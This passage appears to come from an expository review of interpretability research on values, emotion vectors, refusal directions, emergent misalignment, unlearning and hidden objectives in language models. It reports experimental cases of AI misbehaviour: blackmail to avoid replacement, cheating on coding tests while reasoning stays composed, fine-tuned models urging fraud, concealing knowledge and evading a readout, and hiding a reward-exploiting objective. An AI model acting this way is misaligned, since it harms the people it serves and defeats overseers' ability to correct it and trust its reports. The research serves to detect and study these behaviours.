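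The most serious results concern blackmail. In a test scenario, the model, working as an email assistant, learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 percent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the desperation vector raised the rate, and adding the calm vector lowered it. The released model rarely behaves this way.

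Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but with strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten to reveal. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail.

The researchers found a similar pattern in programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one example, the desperation reading rose with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and fell once the trick worked. Across a set of such tasks, steering toward desperation increased cheating and steering toward calm reduced it. In some of the steered runs, the model's written reasoning stayed composed while it cheated, so a reader would have had no warning from its tone.

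These experiments are evidence that the model both writes to the desperation direction and reads from it. Showing how much of the original 22 percent depends on that direction would require ablating it in unsteered runs.

Anthropic claims that these representations affect behaviour in ways that resemble how emotions affect people, and calls them "functional emotions". It does not claim that the model feels anything. The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, not a lasting state of the model. The desperation vector was also active when the model read the executive's anxious emails, so a high reading may reflect the emotion of someone other than the model.

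Desperation can change which considerations determine a model's choice, although it is not a value in Schwartz's sense because it isn't a goal that applies across situations. A model that declines to blackmail anyone in a calm test may do so when it is about to be replaced. A value that normally restrains it could still be present then but have less influence.

Anthropic has since included such readings in its safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it made available only to selected partners. The *System Card* (2026) examines the model's representations of emotion concepts alongside its behaviour and its reports about itself, and has a section on internal representations that mediate destructive actions. Anthropic writes that it remains deeply uncertain whether Claude has experiences or interests that matter morally.

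Peiris (2026) argues that the card's published results fit two explanations. The emotion vectors may track functional emotions that drive the model's behaviour, or they may capture only the emotional side of a richer representation of the situation. Stories about desperate people tend to include deadlines, threats and a lack of good options, so a vector derived from them could represent all of these. If the second explanation is right, steering with "desperation" partly makes the model represent its situation as one with no legitimate options left. Peiris notes that the card does not report emotion vectors and sparse autoencoder features together for the episodes that matter most for alignment, and proposes using the emotion probes on cases where the model strategically concealed something.

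### Value as expected success

A direction that marks things as good or bad may have nothing to do with morality. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) uses "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning how well things are likely to turn out from the current point. For a language model, this is the likelihood that its current approach will achieve its goal.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. At some point the player works out the rule, and in the next paragraph can expect to succeed once the dash is in place. The researchers ran the conversations through Qwen3-8B and, for each one, subtracted the model's average activation before the dash from its average activation after the dash. The mean of these differences over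 all conversations is the value axis.

With 25 new rules, a token written after the rule was satisfied had a higher reading than one written before more than 95 percent of the time. Position could explain part of this difference, since the tokens with higher readings also tended to come later in the paragraph, so the results on other tasks are more persuasive. When Qwen worked on competition mathematics, the reading dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Adding the axis made Qwen backtrack less and say more often that its answer was correct, while subtracting the axis had the opposite effects. Correct code also tended to have higher readings than code with errors.

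After its training as an assistant, Qwen had some of its lowest readings on questions about whether Taiwan is part of China and on a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. The low reading on the synopsis is not a plausible sign that the model disapproves of ballet. The highest readings came from easy requests to extract a few facts from a text in a fixed format.

Training can link this kind of value to a preference. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model to pick a particular word, such as "keyboard", from a list. After training, when the preferred word appeared in the model's own answer, it had the highest reading of all the options in 36 percent of trials, up from 21 percent. When they asked these models to use the preferred word to name parts of a program, the models wrote fewer explanatory comments, as if they were more confident in the code.

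Adding the value axis to an option in the user's message did not make the original model choose that option more often, whereas adding the preference vector to a task in Gemma controlled the choice almost completely. The two studies used different models and kinds of choice, so the comparison is rough. Jiang and colleagues built another axis by comparing the paragraph that first satisfied the rule with the one written after the player had received approval. Adding this axis to an option raised the rate at which Qwen chose that option from 38 to 44 percent. They interpret this axis as a general sense of how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn the user's approval.

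A model could therefore have a high reading on the value axis while writing a blackmail note, if the writing is going well. In the bonus case, a high reading as the model writes "keep the money" would suggest that it expects to complete its answer successfully, but would not indicate whether it gives any weight to the colleague.

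## Comparing models before and after training

Jiang and colleagues could compare each of their 50 trained models with the one they had started from. A similar comparison can help show where a value comes from. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to act as an assistant. If the assistant recommends sharing the bonus because of the colleague's loss, its representation of that loss may have been created by the later training or may already have existed in the base model.

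Suppose a model represents the loss with strength *s*, and a later component adds *w* × *s* to the score for "share". In the base model, *s* is 2 and *w* is 0, so the loss has no effect on the answer. Training raises *w* to 1.5, which adds 3 points to the score for "share". A probe for the loss gives the same reading before and after training, although the advice may have reversed. In this case, training has connected an existing representation to the answer. If *s* had been 0 in the base model, training would have had to create the representation as well.

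Researchers can test for this because the instruct model starts from the base model's weights and has the same dimensions. They can read the same direction in both models to compare *s*, and add it to both models' activations to compare *w*. A value isn't dormant in the base model if only further training can connect it to behavior, because no ordinary input makes the base model act on it.

### Refusal before safety training

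Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this comparison to refusal. They defined each chat model's refusal direction as the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. In an appendix, they measured the cosine similarity between this direction from four chat models and activations in the matching base models. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They conclude that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it.

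Du, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They extracted a separate refusal direction from each version of a model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of two later versions: an "SFT" model trained only on example answers, and the finished instruct model. They then removed each direction while the models read harmful requests and added it on harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

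| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless, unsteered | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | 99 | 79 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. This fits the Llama and Gemma instruct models well. They say the transfer to Qwen failed too, but removing the base direction cut Qwen's refusals from 85 to 13 percent, nearly as far as removing its own direction did. They treat the SFT model as an exception because the base direction made it refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, and they suggest that this model is quick to refuse.

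Part of the low similarity in Llama may come from the choice of token. For each version, the researchers chose the token that gave the most effective direction, which was the fourth from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model and the last in the instruct model. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that the choice among such tokens can decide whether steering works. But token choice can't explain everything, because the base direction also transferred poorly in Gemma, where the researchers used the last token for both versions.

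Both findings can hold because they come from different measurements. Arditi and colleagues measured the base model's activations along the chat model's refusal direction, while Du and colleagues derived a new direction from the base model and used it in the later models. For example, suppose the chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0), and harmful requests in the base model differ from harmless ones by (0.3, 0.95) on average, where the second dimension represents criminal topics. Harmful requests then score 0.3 higher along the chat direction. If scores vary by only about 0.1 within each type of request, this difference separates the two types well, and the chat direction appears to be present in the base model.

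But the base model's own difference has a cosine of only 0.3 with the chat direction. Removing the base model's direction from a chat activation of (1, 0) leaves 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 of the refusal signal, so the chat model still refuses. Adding it supplies only 0.3 of the signal, which may be too little to cause a refusal.

This would also fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. A base model might mainly represent that a request is harmful, while the instruct model also represents that it is about to refuse. Du and colleagues' directions would then differ because the base model's direction mostly captures harmfulness and the instruct model's mostly captures refusal.

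The appendix by Arditi and colleagues shows that the base model writes to the chat direction, but not whether the direction affects the base model's answers. Earlier work by Connor Kissane and colleagues, which Du and colleagues cite, tested this and found that an instruct model's refusal direction also works in its base model. Without steering, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21 percent of harmful requests when Du and colleagues presented them as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, so some connection between harm and refusal existed before safety training.

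Du and colleagues applied the same method to truthfulness, deriving a direction from true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The directions from the base and later versions of Llama were very similar. Adding the base model's direction to the instruct model flipped its "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers about as well as adding the instruct model's own. So the method doesn't always produce the low similarity found for refusal.

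It is hard to say which case a value would resemble. A model needs some concept of benevolence to predict human text, as it needs some concept of truth, so the concept of benevolence could survive later training unchanged. A tendency to give benevolent advice as an assistant may be more like refusal. An experimenter who compares only directions for the concept could find no change and miss how training altered the model's choices.

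### From bad advice to a toxic persona

OpenAI researchers have made the most detailed comparison of this kind. They started from a result by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small dataset) to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions with correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. They then asked 44 unrelated questions and had another model judge whether the answers showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

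Training on any of the sets of incorrect advice caused broad misalignment, while training on the correct sets did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asks for ten ways to make money quickly. The original GPT-4o begins with freelance work. After training on bad advice about cars, it begins with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

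To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using ordinary pretraining text. They expected the features behind this generalisation to have formed during pretraining. They then applied the autoencoder to the assistant before and after fine-tuning and ranked the entries by how much their average activation on the 44 questions had risen.

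They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features. For the 40 that produced the most misalignment, they raised the strength until about 10 percent of answers became incoherent. This left ten features with strong effects. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", was tenth in the original ranking. In web text, it activates on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a fighter pilot laughing about shooting at a crowd. Several others involve sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

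Adding the toxic-persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment, almost completely for the model trained on insecure code but less for the one trained on bad legal advice. Across all the subjects, the rise in this feature also perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones.

Another experiment suggests why training strengthens the feature. Wang and colleagues added the feature's direction to the original model's activations as the model processed the training data, and measured how well it predicted the answers. Prediction improved on every set of incorrect advice and worsened on almost every set of correct advice. Activating the persona is therefore one way to fit the bad answers. Because the persona is also associated with robbery and fraud, the model would give worse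 advice on other subjects too.

The feature doesn't account for everything the models do. Steering GPT-4o with it made the model recommend more illegal acts but no less accurate, whereas steering with a feature for satire made it less accurate. The fine-tuned models also had different faults, and no single feature reproduced any one model's pattern of faults.

This persona may be dormant in the ordinary assistant, because the feature is active there on prompts that tell the assistant to play a character without moral limits. Its peak activation is higher on such a prompt than on a harmless one about 96 percent of the time. To show that the persona is dormant, the researchers would also have to subtract the feature on those prompts and check that the model stops playing the character. Even then, they would have found a dormant character rather than a single value, since the character may combine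 cruelty, greed and a taste for provocation.

Measuring the feature can also reveal a change that isn't visible in the model's answers. When only 5 percent of the training data was incorrect, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but measured misalignment was zero. The share of incorrect data at which misalignment first appeared ranged from 25 to 75 percent, depending on the subject.

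Reversing the training gave a similar result. Retraining the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code brought it back to almost no misalignment. Retraining it on correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the toxic-persona feature stayed above its original level, and this model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. A model could therefore answer the test questions well while the persona remained slightly strengthened.

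### Features that weaken, and a replication

Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much their activation rose after training. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported the same analysis for the features whose activation fell most. Many of these features concern answering questions or giving advice. The one that fell most responds to explanatory text on the web. In conversations, it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

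Raising this "assistant persona" feature reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1 percent in all the misaligned models. No other feature in the analysis worked as well, and the others that restored alignment made the answers less coherent. But many of the features that restored alignment caused little misalignment when the researchers subtracted them from the original model. OpenAI interprets the toxic persona as causing misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it.

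OpenAI also concludes that bad-advice training suppresses the assistant features. The model computes these features less strongly after the training, so this isn't suppression in the sense used for values. The "assistant persona" feature also probably doesn't represent any concern for people, since adding it turned answers into "clear, neutral, practical advice" and subtracting it made them creative and whimsical. A model can stop recommending bank robbery because it returns to the role of an assistant, without any feature for honesty or benevolence becoming stronger.

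*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) partly replicates the original result in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They trained sparse autoencoders on the instruct models instead of the base models, and included some chat data in the autoencoders' training set. They subtracted each original model's average activation from that of its fine-tuned version, then found the 200 autoencoder directions closest to the difference. These included features for evil characters, manipulation and sarcasm.

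The researchers set ten selected features to zero in one layer of each model. This clearly reduced misaligned answers but didn't eliminate them. Wang and colleagues had subtracted a chosen amount of a feature, so setting features to zero is better evidence that the fine-tuned models depend on such features at their normal strength. Zeroing ten equally active but unrelated features would show how specific the effect is.

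In Llama, the cosines between the ten features and the overall change ranged from 0.08 to 0.13. These are well above the cosines of random directions, so the matches are real. But if the ten directions are roughly at right angles, together they cover only about 11 percent of the change's squared length. The rest is in other directions, though much of it may not affect the answers.

In Llama, many of the features also grew stronger after training on *good* medical advice, though usually by less. The researchers suggest, with very low confidence, that the chat model normally suppresses these features and that any fine-tuning weakens the suppression slightly. Narrow fine-tuning also leaves traces in activations on unrelated text, so a feature that changes after training may have little to do with the behaviour being studied. Showing that training has weakened benevolence therefore requires a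 comparison with training on harmless data.

### What a base model's dictionary can't show

These studies can easily give the impression that fine-tuning only turns existing features up or down. In Wang and colleagues' study, this is partly because they learned the dictionary from the base model, so it can represent only changes in that model's features.

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and later training creates a feature with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). When this feature is active at strength 1, the first entry reads 0.6. A researcher would conclude that training had strengthened an old feature. The component of 0.8 along the third axis, which is 64 percent of the squared length, appears only as reconstruction error, where few people look for values.

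The toxic persona can't be a product of this mistake, because it was active in the base model on web text. But we can't tell from the dictionary whether fine-tuning also created something new. One could test this by splitting the change in activations into the part the dictionary reconstructs and the part it misses, then adding each part separately to the original model. If the missed part alone caused bad advice, the explanation based on old features would be incomplete.

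Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a relatively easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and they compared models before and after a brief, narrow course of training, whereas turning a base model into an assistant takes much more training. The open-weight replication found tentative evidence that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text yielded fewer relevant features than those trained with chat data. All of these dictionaries came from the same instruct model, so the difference reflects the choice of text and doesn't show that the base model lacks the features.

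The choice of instrument can even determine whether a model seems to have changed much at all. In a 2026 study of fine-tuning, raw activations before and after training kept a cosine similarity above 0.96, while their dictionary codes fell as low as 0.56. The two numbers are compatible. Suppose an activation consists of a component of length 10 that is present on every text and features with a combined length of 2 at right angles to it. If training changes the features until their cosine with the old ones is 0.56, the cosine for the whole activation is still

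(10² + 2² × 0.56) / (10² + 2²) ≈ 0.98.

The raw comparison then mostly measures the part that stays the same. But dictionary codes can exaggerate a change. If two entries have nearly identical directions and the autoencoder keeps only the stronger, a tiny shift in the activation can switch one off and the other on. The code looks completely different although the model has hardly changed. To interpret a figure like 0.56, researchers need to know how much the codes differ after harmless changes, such as rewording the input or fine-tuning on neutral text.

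The weaker match between value vectors and Schwartz's circle in an instruct model is open to similar doubt. Training may have changed how the model uses its values, or only how well the method extracts them.

### When a shared dictionary invents new features

Researchers could learn one dictionary from both models to capture features that a dictionary learned only from the base model might miss. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced a tool for this, the crosscoder, in 2024. Each entry has one strength and a separate direction for each model, which the crosscoder uses to reconstruct both models' activations on the same text. An entry with a long direction in the instruct model and almost none in the base model looks like a feature that later training created.

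This label can be wrong because of the penalty that keeps the code sparse. In a common version, the penalty for an entry is proportional to its strength times the sum of its two lengths. Take a feature that has strength 1 in the instruct model and 0.2 in the base model. If the entry's own strength is fixed at 1, and *c* and *b* are its lengths in the two models, training minimises

(1 − *c*)² + (0.2 − *b*)² + λ(*c* + *b*).

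The penalty shortens each direction by λ/2, but not below zero. With λ = 0.4, *c* is 0.8 and *b* is 0. The feature therefore looks new in the crosscoder, although the base model also computes it, at a fifth of the strength.

Even a feature that is equally strong in both models can look new. A shared entry with length 1 in each model adds 2λ to the penalty. Two separate entries, one for each model, add λ each, for the same total. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared entry, and the crosscoder may learn one copy of the feature that seems to have disappeared and another that seems to have appeared.

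Julian Minder and colleagues identified problems with crosscoders in 2025 and proposed ways to reduce them. A design that limits the number of active entries, like TopK, removes the pressure to shorten directions. It also favours a shared entry, which takes up one place where two separate entries would take up two. Researchers can also test whether the direction of an entry that looks new helps to reconstruct the base model's activations. Without such a check, a benevolence entry found only in the instruct model is weak evidence that later training created the feature.

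### Steering a base model into later behaviour

If later training mainly connects existing representations, an experimenter should be able to make some of the same connections by steering the base model. The strongest evidence so far concerns reasoning. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Constantin Venhoff and colleagues steered base models with vectors for reasoning steps, at points chosen with the help of a model trained to reason at length. Steering about 12 percent of tokens closed up to 91 percent of the gap in mathematical performance between the base and reasoning models, without changing the weights.

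This result is hard to dismiss because the models were tested on mathematics, and a vector that merely favours one answer can't solve hundreds of different problems. The base models must have contributed most of the computation. But the experimenters supplied the timing, which may be much of what the models learned in later training.

A study of values would need an equally demanding test. Pushing a base model towards "share" in the bonus case proves little, since there are only two options. The researchers would have to derive a benevolence vector from the base model's own activations, add it at points chosen with the help of the instruct model, and predict the instruct model's choices across many varied dilemmas. They would also need the usual controls for steering experiments. Success would show that the base model could already work out which choice was benevolent and mainly lacked the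 tendency to make it.

### Predicting what training on one value will change

Researchers can also test whether a model's existing representations matter by using them to predict the results of training. An October 2026 study of 66 values used activations to predict how training a model on one value changes the others. The persona-vector study had already used activations to predict which traits a dataset would instil.

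In a simple geometric model, researchers could predict the side effects of training on one value from the angles between its direction and those of other values, which they can measure beforehand. Suppose training on benevolence moves a model's activations two units along the benevolence direction. The reading for universalism rises by 0.8 if its direction has a cosine of 0.4 with the benevolence direction, and the reading for power falls by 0.6 if its cosine is −0.3.

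Predicting how training will change a model is a harder test than finding the same angles as in Schwartz's circle, because the training results can contradict the prediction. But the angles could still reflect only what the model knows about how people's values go together. Training might turn that knowledge into tendencies that didn't govern any of the model's choices before. As with the circle, a text encoder would be a useful comparison. The results would depend on how the particular model represents its values if its activations predicted the changes clearly better than the encoder did, and especially if two models with different activations changed differently, each as predicted.

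## Tests on models where the answer is known

Researchers can test whether a model's activations predict the effects of training by training the model. There is no comparable test for a claim that a model lacks a value, because nobody knows everything that an ordinary language model represents. Researchers can get around this by building models in which they know the answer, for example by training in a feature and then hiding it. They can then count how often a method finds the feature.

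### How much a million silent inputs prove

Suppose a researcher has a reliable reading for benevolence and runs a million requests through a model, and the reading never rises. This can't prove absence, but it limits how common requests that activate benevolence can be. If a fraction *p* of requests activates the representation, *n* independent requests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

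*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

so after a million silent requests, the 95 percent upper bound on the frequency is about three in a million.

At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day could receive 300 that set off the trigger. The same search would have about a 99 percent chance of missing a trigger that occurs once in 100 million requests, and lowering the bound to that frequency would take 300 million requests.

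The calculation assumes that the requests are a random sample of those the model will receive. A million requests written from ten templates are closer to ten tests than to a million. The calculation also assumes that the reading detects every activation. If it detects only 60 percent, the bound rises from three in a million to five in a million. If the reading rises by chance on one request in 100,000, a million requests will produce about ten false alarms, so each apparent detection needs an ablation to check that the advice depends on it.

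A researcher who knows which requests could activate a value can get a tighter bound by testing only those. Suppose one request in 100 puts somebody's welfare at stake, and benevolence can become active only on such requests. Testing a million of them without finding it active then bounds its frequency at three in 100 million of all requests. The tighter bound is wrong if the value has a trigger that nobody thought of.

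### A feature hidden behind a threshold

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained small networks to suppress a known feature. Each network resembles the toy models of superposition. It compresses 16 features into four dimensions and then reconstructs them, and each feature is present in one input in ten. In 100 of these networks, they gave two features, A and B, opposite directions. After training each network to reconstruct its inputs, they held the compressed representation fixed and trained the output for B towards zero.

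That output is ReLU(*s* + *b*), where *s* is a score computed from the compressed representation and *b* is a bias. Suppose *s* is 0.8 when B is present, and training has moved *b* from 0 to −1. The output is then ReLU(0.8 − 1) = 0, although the network still computes *s* = 0.8. Restoring the old bias changes the output to ReLU(0.8 + 0) = 0.8.

In the trained networks, restoring the bias brought back part of the ability to detect B. The output ranked a random input with B above a random input without it 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.5 percent under suppression and 50 percent by chance. A threshold that wrongly flagged about 1 percent of inputs without B detected only 35.5 percent of those with B.

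Much of this weakness existed before the suppression. In a separate set of 30 such networks, the ranking score was 85.3 percent before suppression and 82.0 percent after restoration. A and B have opposite directions, so A alone at strength 0.3 contributes the same activation as A at 0.6 together with B at 0.3, and no readout can give the right answer for both.

Samanta and colleagues also tried a patch that replaces the ReLU with the absolute value of *s* + *b*, which raises the output without recovering the feature. With the numbers above, B alone gives |0.8 − 1| = 0.2, but A alone gives |−0.8 − 1| = 1.8. An experimenter who tested only inputs with B would see the output rise from zero and might conclude that the patch had recovered the feature. But the patched output ranked inputs correctly only 15.9 percent of the time, and it averaged 0.77 on an empty input. A steering vector that makes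 a model recommend sharing the bonus has the same problem if the model also recommends sharing it with someone who did none of the work.

The paper recommends testing inputs that lack the target, measuring the output's size separately from how well it detects and reconstructs the target, and stating which parts of the representation could change during training.

Networks that use the smoother GELU function in place of the ReLU show why the second check is needed. Suppression shrank their output for B to about a twentieth of its former size, small enough to seem silent if judged by size alone, but the output still ranked inputs almost exactly as well as before.

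The third check matters because the hidden signal survived in the main experiment only while the compressed representation stayed fixed. When the researchers let it change at the same rate as the rest of the network, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then recovered nothing, and a linear probe did little better than chance. A more flexible probe, made of many decision trees, still scored 72.2 percent, so B was not quite absent, but it was too faint to use, and a small amount of noise brought this probe down to chance as well.

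B's direction shrank even without any training against B. When Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, the direction almost disappeared, because B interfered with those outputs and no longer helped with anything. When they repeated this with B removed from the inputs, its direction kept its full length.

If language models behave similarly, further training would wear away a suppressed value, which it keeps triggering but never uses, and leave intact a dormant value, whose trigger never comes up. This is speculative, since the network is tiny and its features are known inputs that occur independently. The researchers do not claim that language models forget in the same way. Their repair also relies on a bias saved from an earlier copy of the network, which an outside auditor may not have.

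### Concealed, erased or never known

Researchers can make a language model withhold facts it knows, or try to train the facts out of it, and then check whether a method distinguishes the two cases. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) borrows a technique from forensic psychology in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and measures which one gets the strongest response.

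In Dingeto's version, the model reads a multiple-choice question, and Dingeto records its activation at the last token of each option. Dingeto then averages the difference between the activations for the right and wrong options, using questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. This average difference gives a direction. On a new question, the option with the highest reading along that direction counts as the one the model recognises as correct. The table shows how often that option was correct; chance would give 25 percent.

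| Model | Treatment | Correct answer recognised | Same, for questions the model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Training to answer wrongly unless a trigger appears | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Password lock, from other researchers | 93% | about 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Unlearning of hazardous knowledge (RMU method) | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unlearning, biology questions (RMU method) | 36% | 35% |
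| Qwen2.5-7B | Unlearning, biology questions (NPO method) | 38% | 35% |

Before unlearning, both models scored 85 percent. The readout therefore clearly distinguished concealment from unlearning in these cases. In a third model, zephyr-7b-beta, unlearning lowered recognition from 91 percent only to 46 or 51 percent, depending on the method.

The direction also affects answers. When Dingeto added it to a wrong option, Gemma chose that option 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions. An ablation did not show that the model needs the direction.

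The models that conceal answers don't fit neatly into any of the four states. They compute the right answer without giving it, as in suppression, but a trigger or password makes them give it, as with a dormant value.

A low reading is harder to interpret than a high one. Dingeto notes that the method can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. It also can't rule out evasion. After one model was trained specifically to defeat the readout, its readings fell to the level for unknown questions, but it still scored 71 percent when given the trigger to answer properly. The test requires access to activations and a set of candidate answers. Flagging concealment in a deployed model also requires an earlier copy of that model.

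Readings after unlearning may also be low because a linear readout is too simple. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder on each layer of several unlearned models to write out the forgotten answers. They report that RMU had looked successful under linear probes, but that their decoders recovered substantial information. In one example, a model unlearned with NPO dated Elton John's stag party to 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. The difference between linear probes and decoders resembles the one between the linear and tree-based probes for B.

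A proof in the same paper explains how an answer can be present in the activations but missing from the output. Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same choice as scores of 7 and 6. If moving along a direction changes all the scores equally, information stored along it has no effect on what the model writes. But a trained decoder may guess some answers from the question or from patterns in its training examples. Running the same decoder on a model that never saw the facts would show how many answers the decoder can guess.

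Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models facts about 200 invented authors and then trained them to claim ignorance about a few. Steering along a single direction restored about 50 percent of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90 percent in Gemma-2-9B, while random directions restored much less. These figures are upper bounds because the researchers tuned the steering strength on the same facts they tested. They also needed the model from before unlearning to find the direction.

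They derived the direction by unlearning a different set of authors, so the direction could hardly have supplied the missing facts. Those facts must have come from the model, which is strong evidence of suppression.

However, the inference that works for facts fails for the value in the bonus case. A vector that restores an invented author's birthplace has to draw on something the model has stored, because there are countless possible answers, whereas a vector that changes "keep" to "share" does not need to draw on stored information.

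### Does quick relearning show that something was there?

Researchers also infer retained knowledge from how quickly a model relearns. In tests on news articles, Reisizadeh and colleagues took models that had been trained to forget material and retrained them for 75 steps on a small part of it. The models recovered much of what they had seemed to forget, and the researchers conclude that the knowledge was never fully erased. One could argue similarly about values that if a few examples of generous advice make a model generous, its generosity was probably dormant.

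This assumes that a model can't learn something new nearly as quickly. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) proves that a modest number of fine-tuning examples can be enough for a simple network to learn a feature it lacked. The network starts with *m* features, and the new task requires one more, at right angles to all the others. A spare neuron starts with a tiny length and a random direction. If the output weights adapt much faster than the neurons' directions, the spare neuron turns towards the missing feature while the old neurons barely move.

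This takes a number of examples proportional to the dimension *d*, regardless of how many features the network had before. Learning all the features from scratch takes a number at least proportional to *m* × *d*. In one experiment, with *d* = 500 and *m* = 20, the method worked well with 4,000 examples, or eight per dimension.

The proof has conditions that language models don't meet. It covers only two-layer networks and requires *d* to be at least a constant times *m*². If that constant were 1, a network with 4,096 dimensions could start with at most 64 features, far fewer than superposition allows. The result concerns the number of examples rather than the training time, and the spare neuron barely moves for an initial period proportional to *m*.

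Boursier and Flammarion's result shows that when a model with a few thousand dimensions relearns a value from many thousands of examples, this is poor evidence that the value was already there but dormant. The result doesn't show that a language model could learn a new value from a handful of examples. Relearning from 20 examples would therefore be more suggestive of dormancy, though even then training may only have connected an existing concept to the answer.

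A better test would include a control model that has never had the value. If the two models need about the same number of examples to learn it, quick learning isn't evidence that the value was dormant. With facts, researchers can also train a model on facts about one invented author and check whether it recovers facts about another. If it does, the model must have kept them, because nobody can work out one author's birthplace from another's. This doesn't work for values, because a model that learns generosity from examples about colleagues may extend it to neighbours whether it is relearning the value or learning it for the first time.

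### Models with a planted objective

For values, researchers can avoid part of this problem by planting an objective so arbitrary that a model would be unlikely to have it otherwise. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed errors in the systems that score AI answers during training. One supposed error was that recipes containing chocolate received higher scores. The model learned about these errors from invented documents, and it exploited even some that it had not practiced exploiting in training. The researchers then trained it to conceal the objective.

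Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed. The three teams' success therefore depended on access to the training data as well as on interpretability, since the data contained documents describing the errors.

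Of these tests, this one bears most directly on what a model pursues, but the planted objective was active in ordinary answers, such as recipes. It was hard to find mainly because the model did not reveal it. A value that becomes active on one request in 100 million would be much harder to find. The auditors would also need to examine models without a planted objective to show how often they wrongly report one.

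*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger set of 33 models. Training had taught 20 of them false facts, six to give bad advice, six to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one to favor cats. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the differences between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words and used them for steering.

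The model with a preference for cats had learned it from training only on number sequences. Even so, the activation differences on unrelated text translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An agent based on GPT-5 received such words for each model, along with samples of steered text. With five queries to the models, it identified the general subject of the training in 91 percent of cases and specific details in 30 percent. An agent without the activation differences reached 39 percent and 1 percent, even with 50 queries.

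A detection rate of 91 percent would make a failed search strong evidence of absence, provided false alarms are rare. But the rate probably depends on how narrow the training was. When all the training examples share a subject, a model can predict them better by representing that subject constantly, even on unrelated text. The researchers tested this by replacing the activation along the trace with the original model's. The models then predicted their fine-tuning data worse, as expected if they use the trace.

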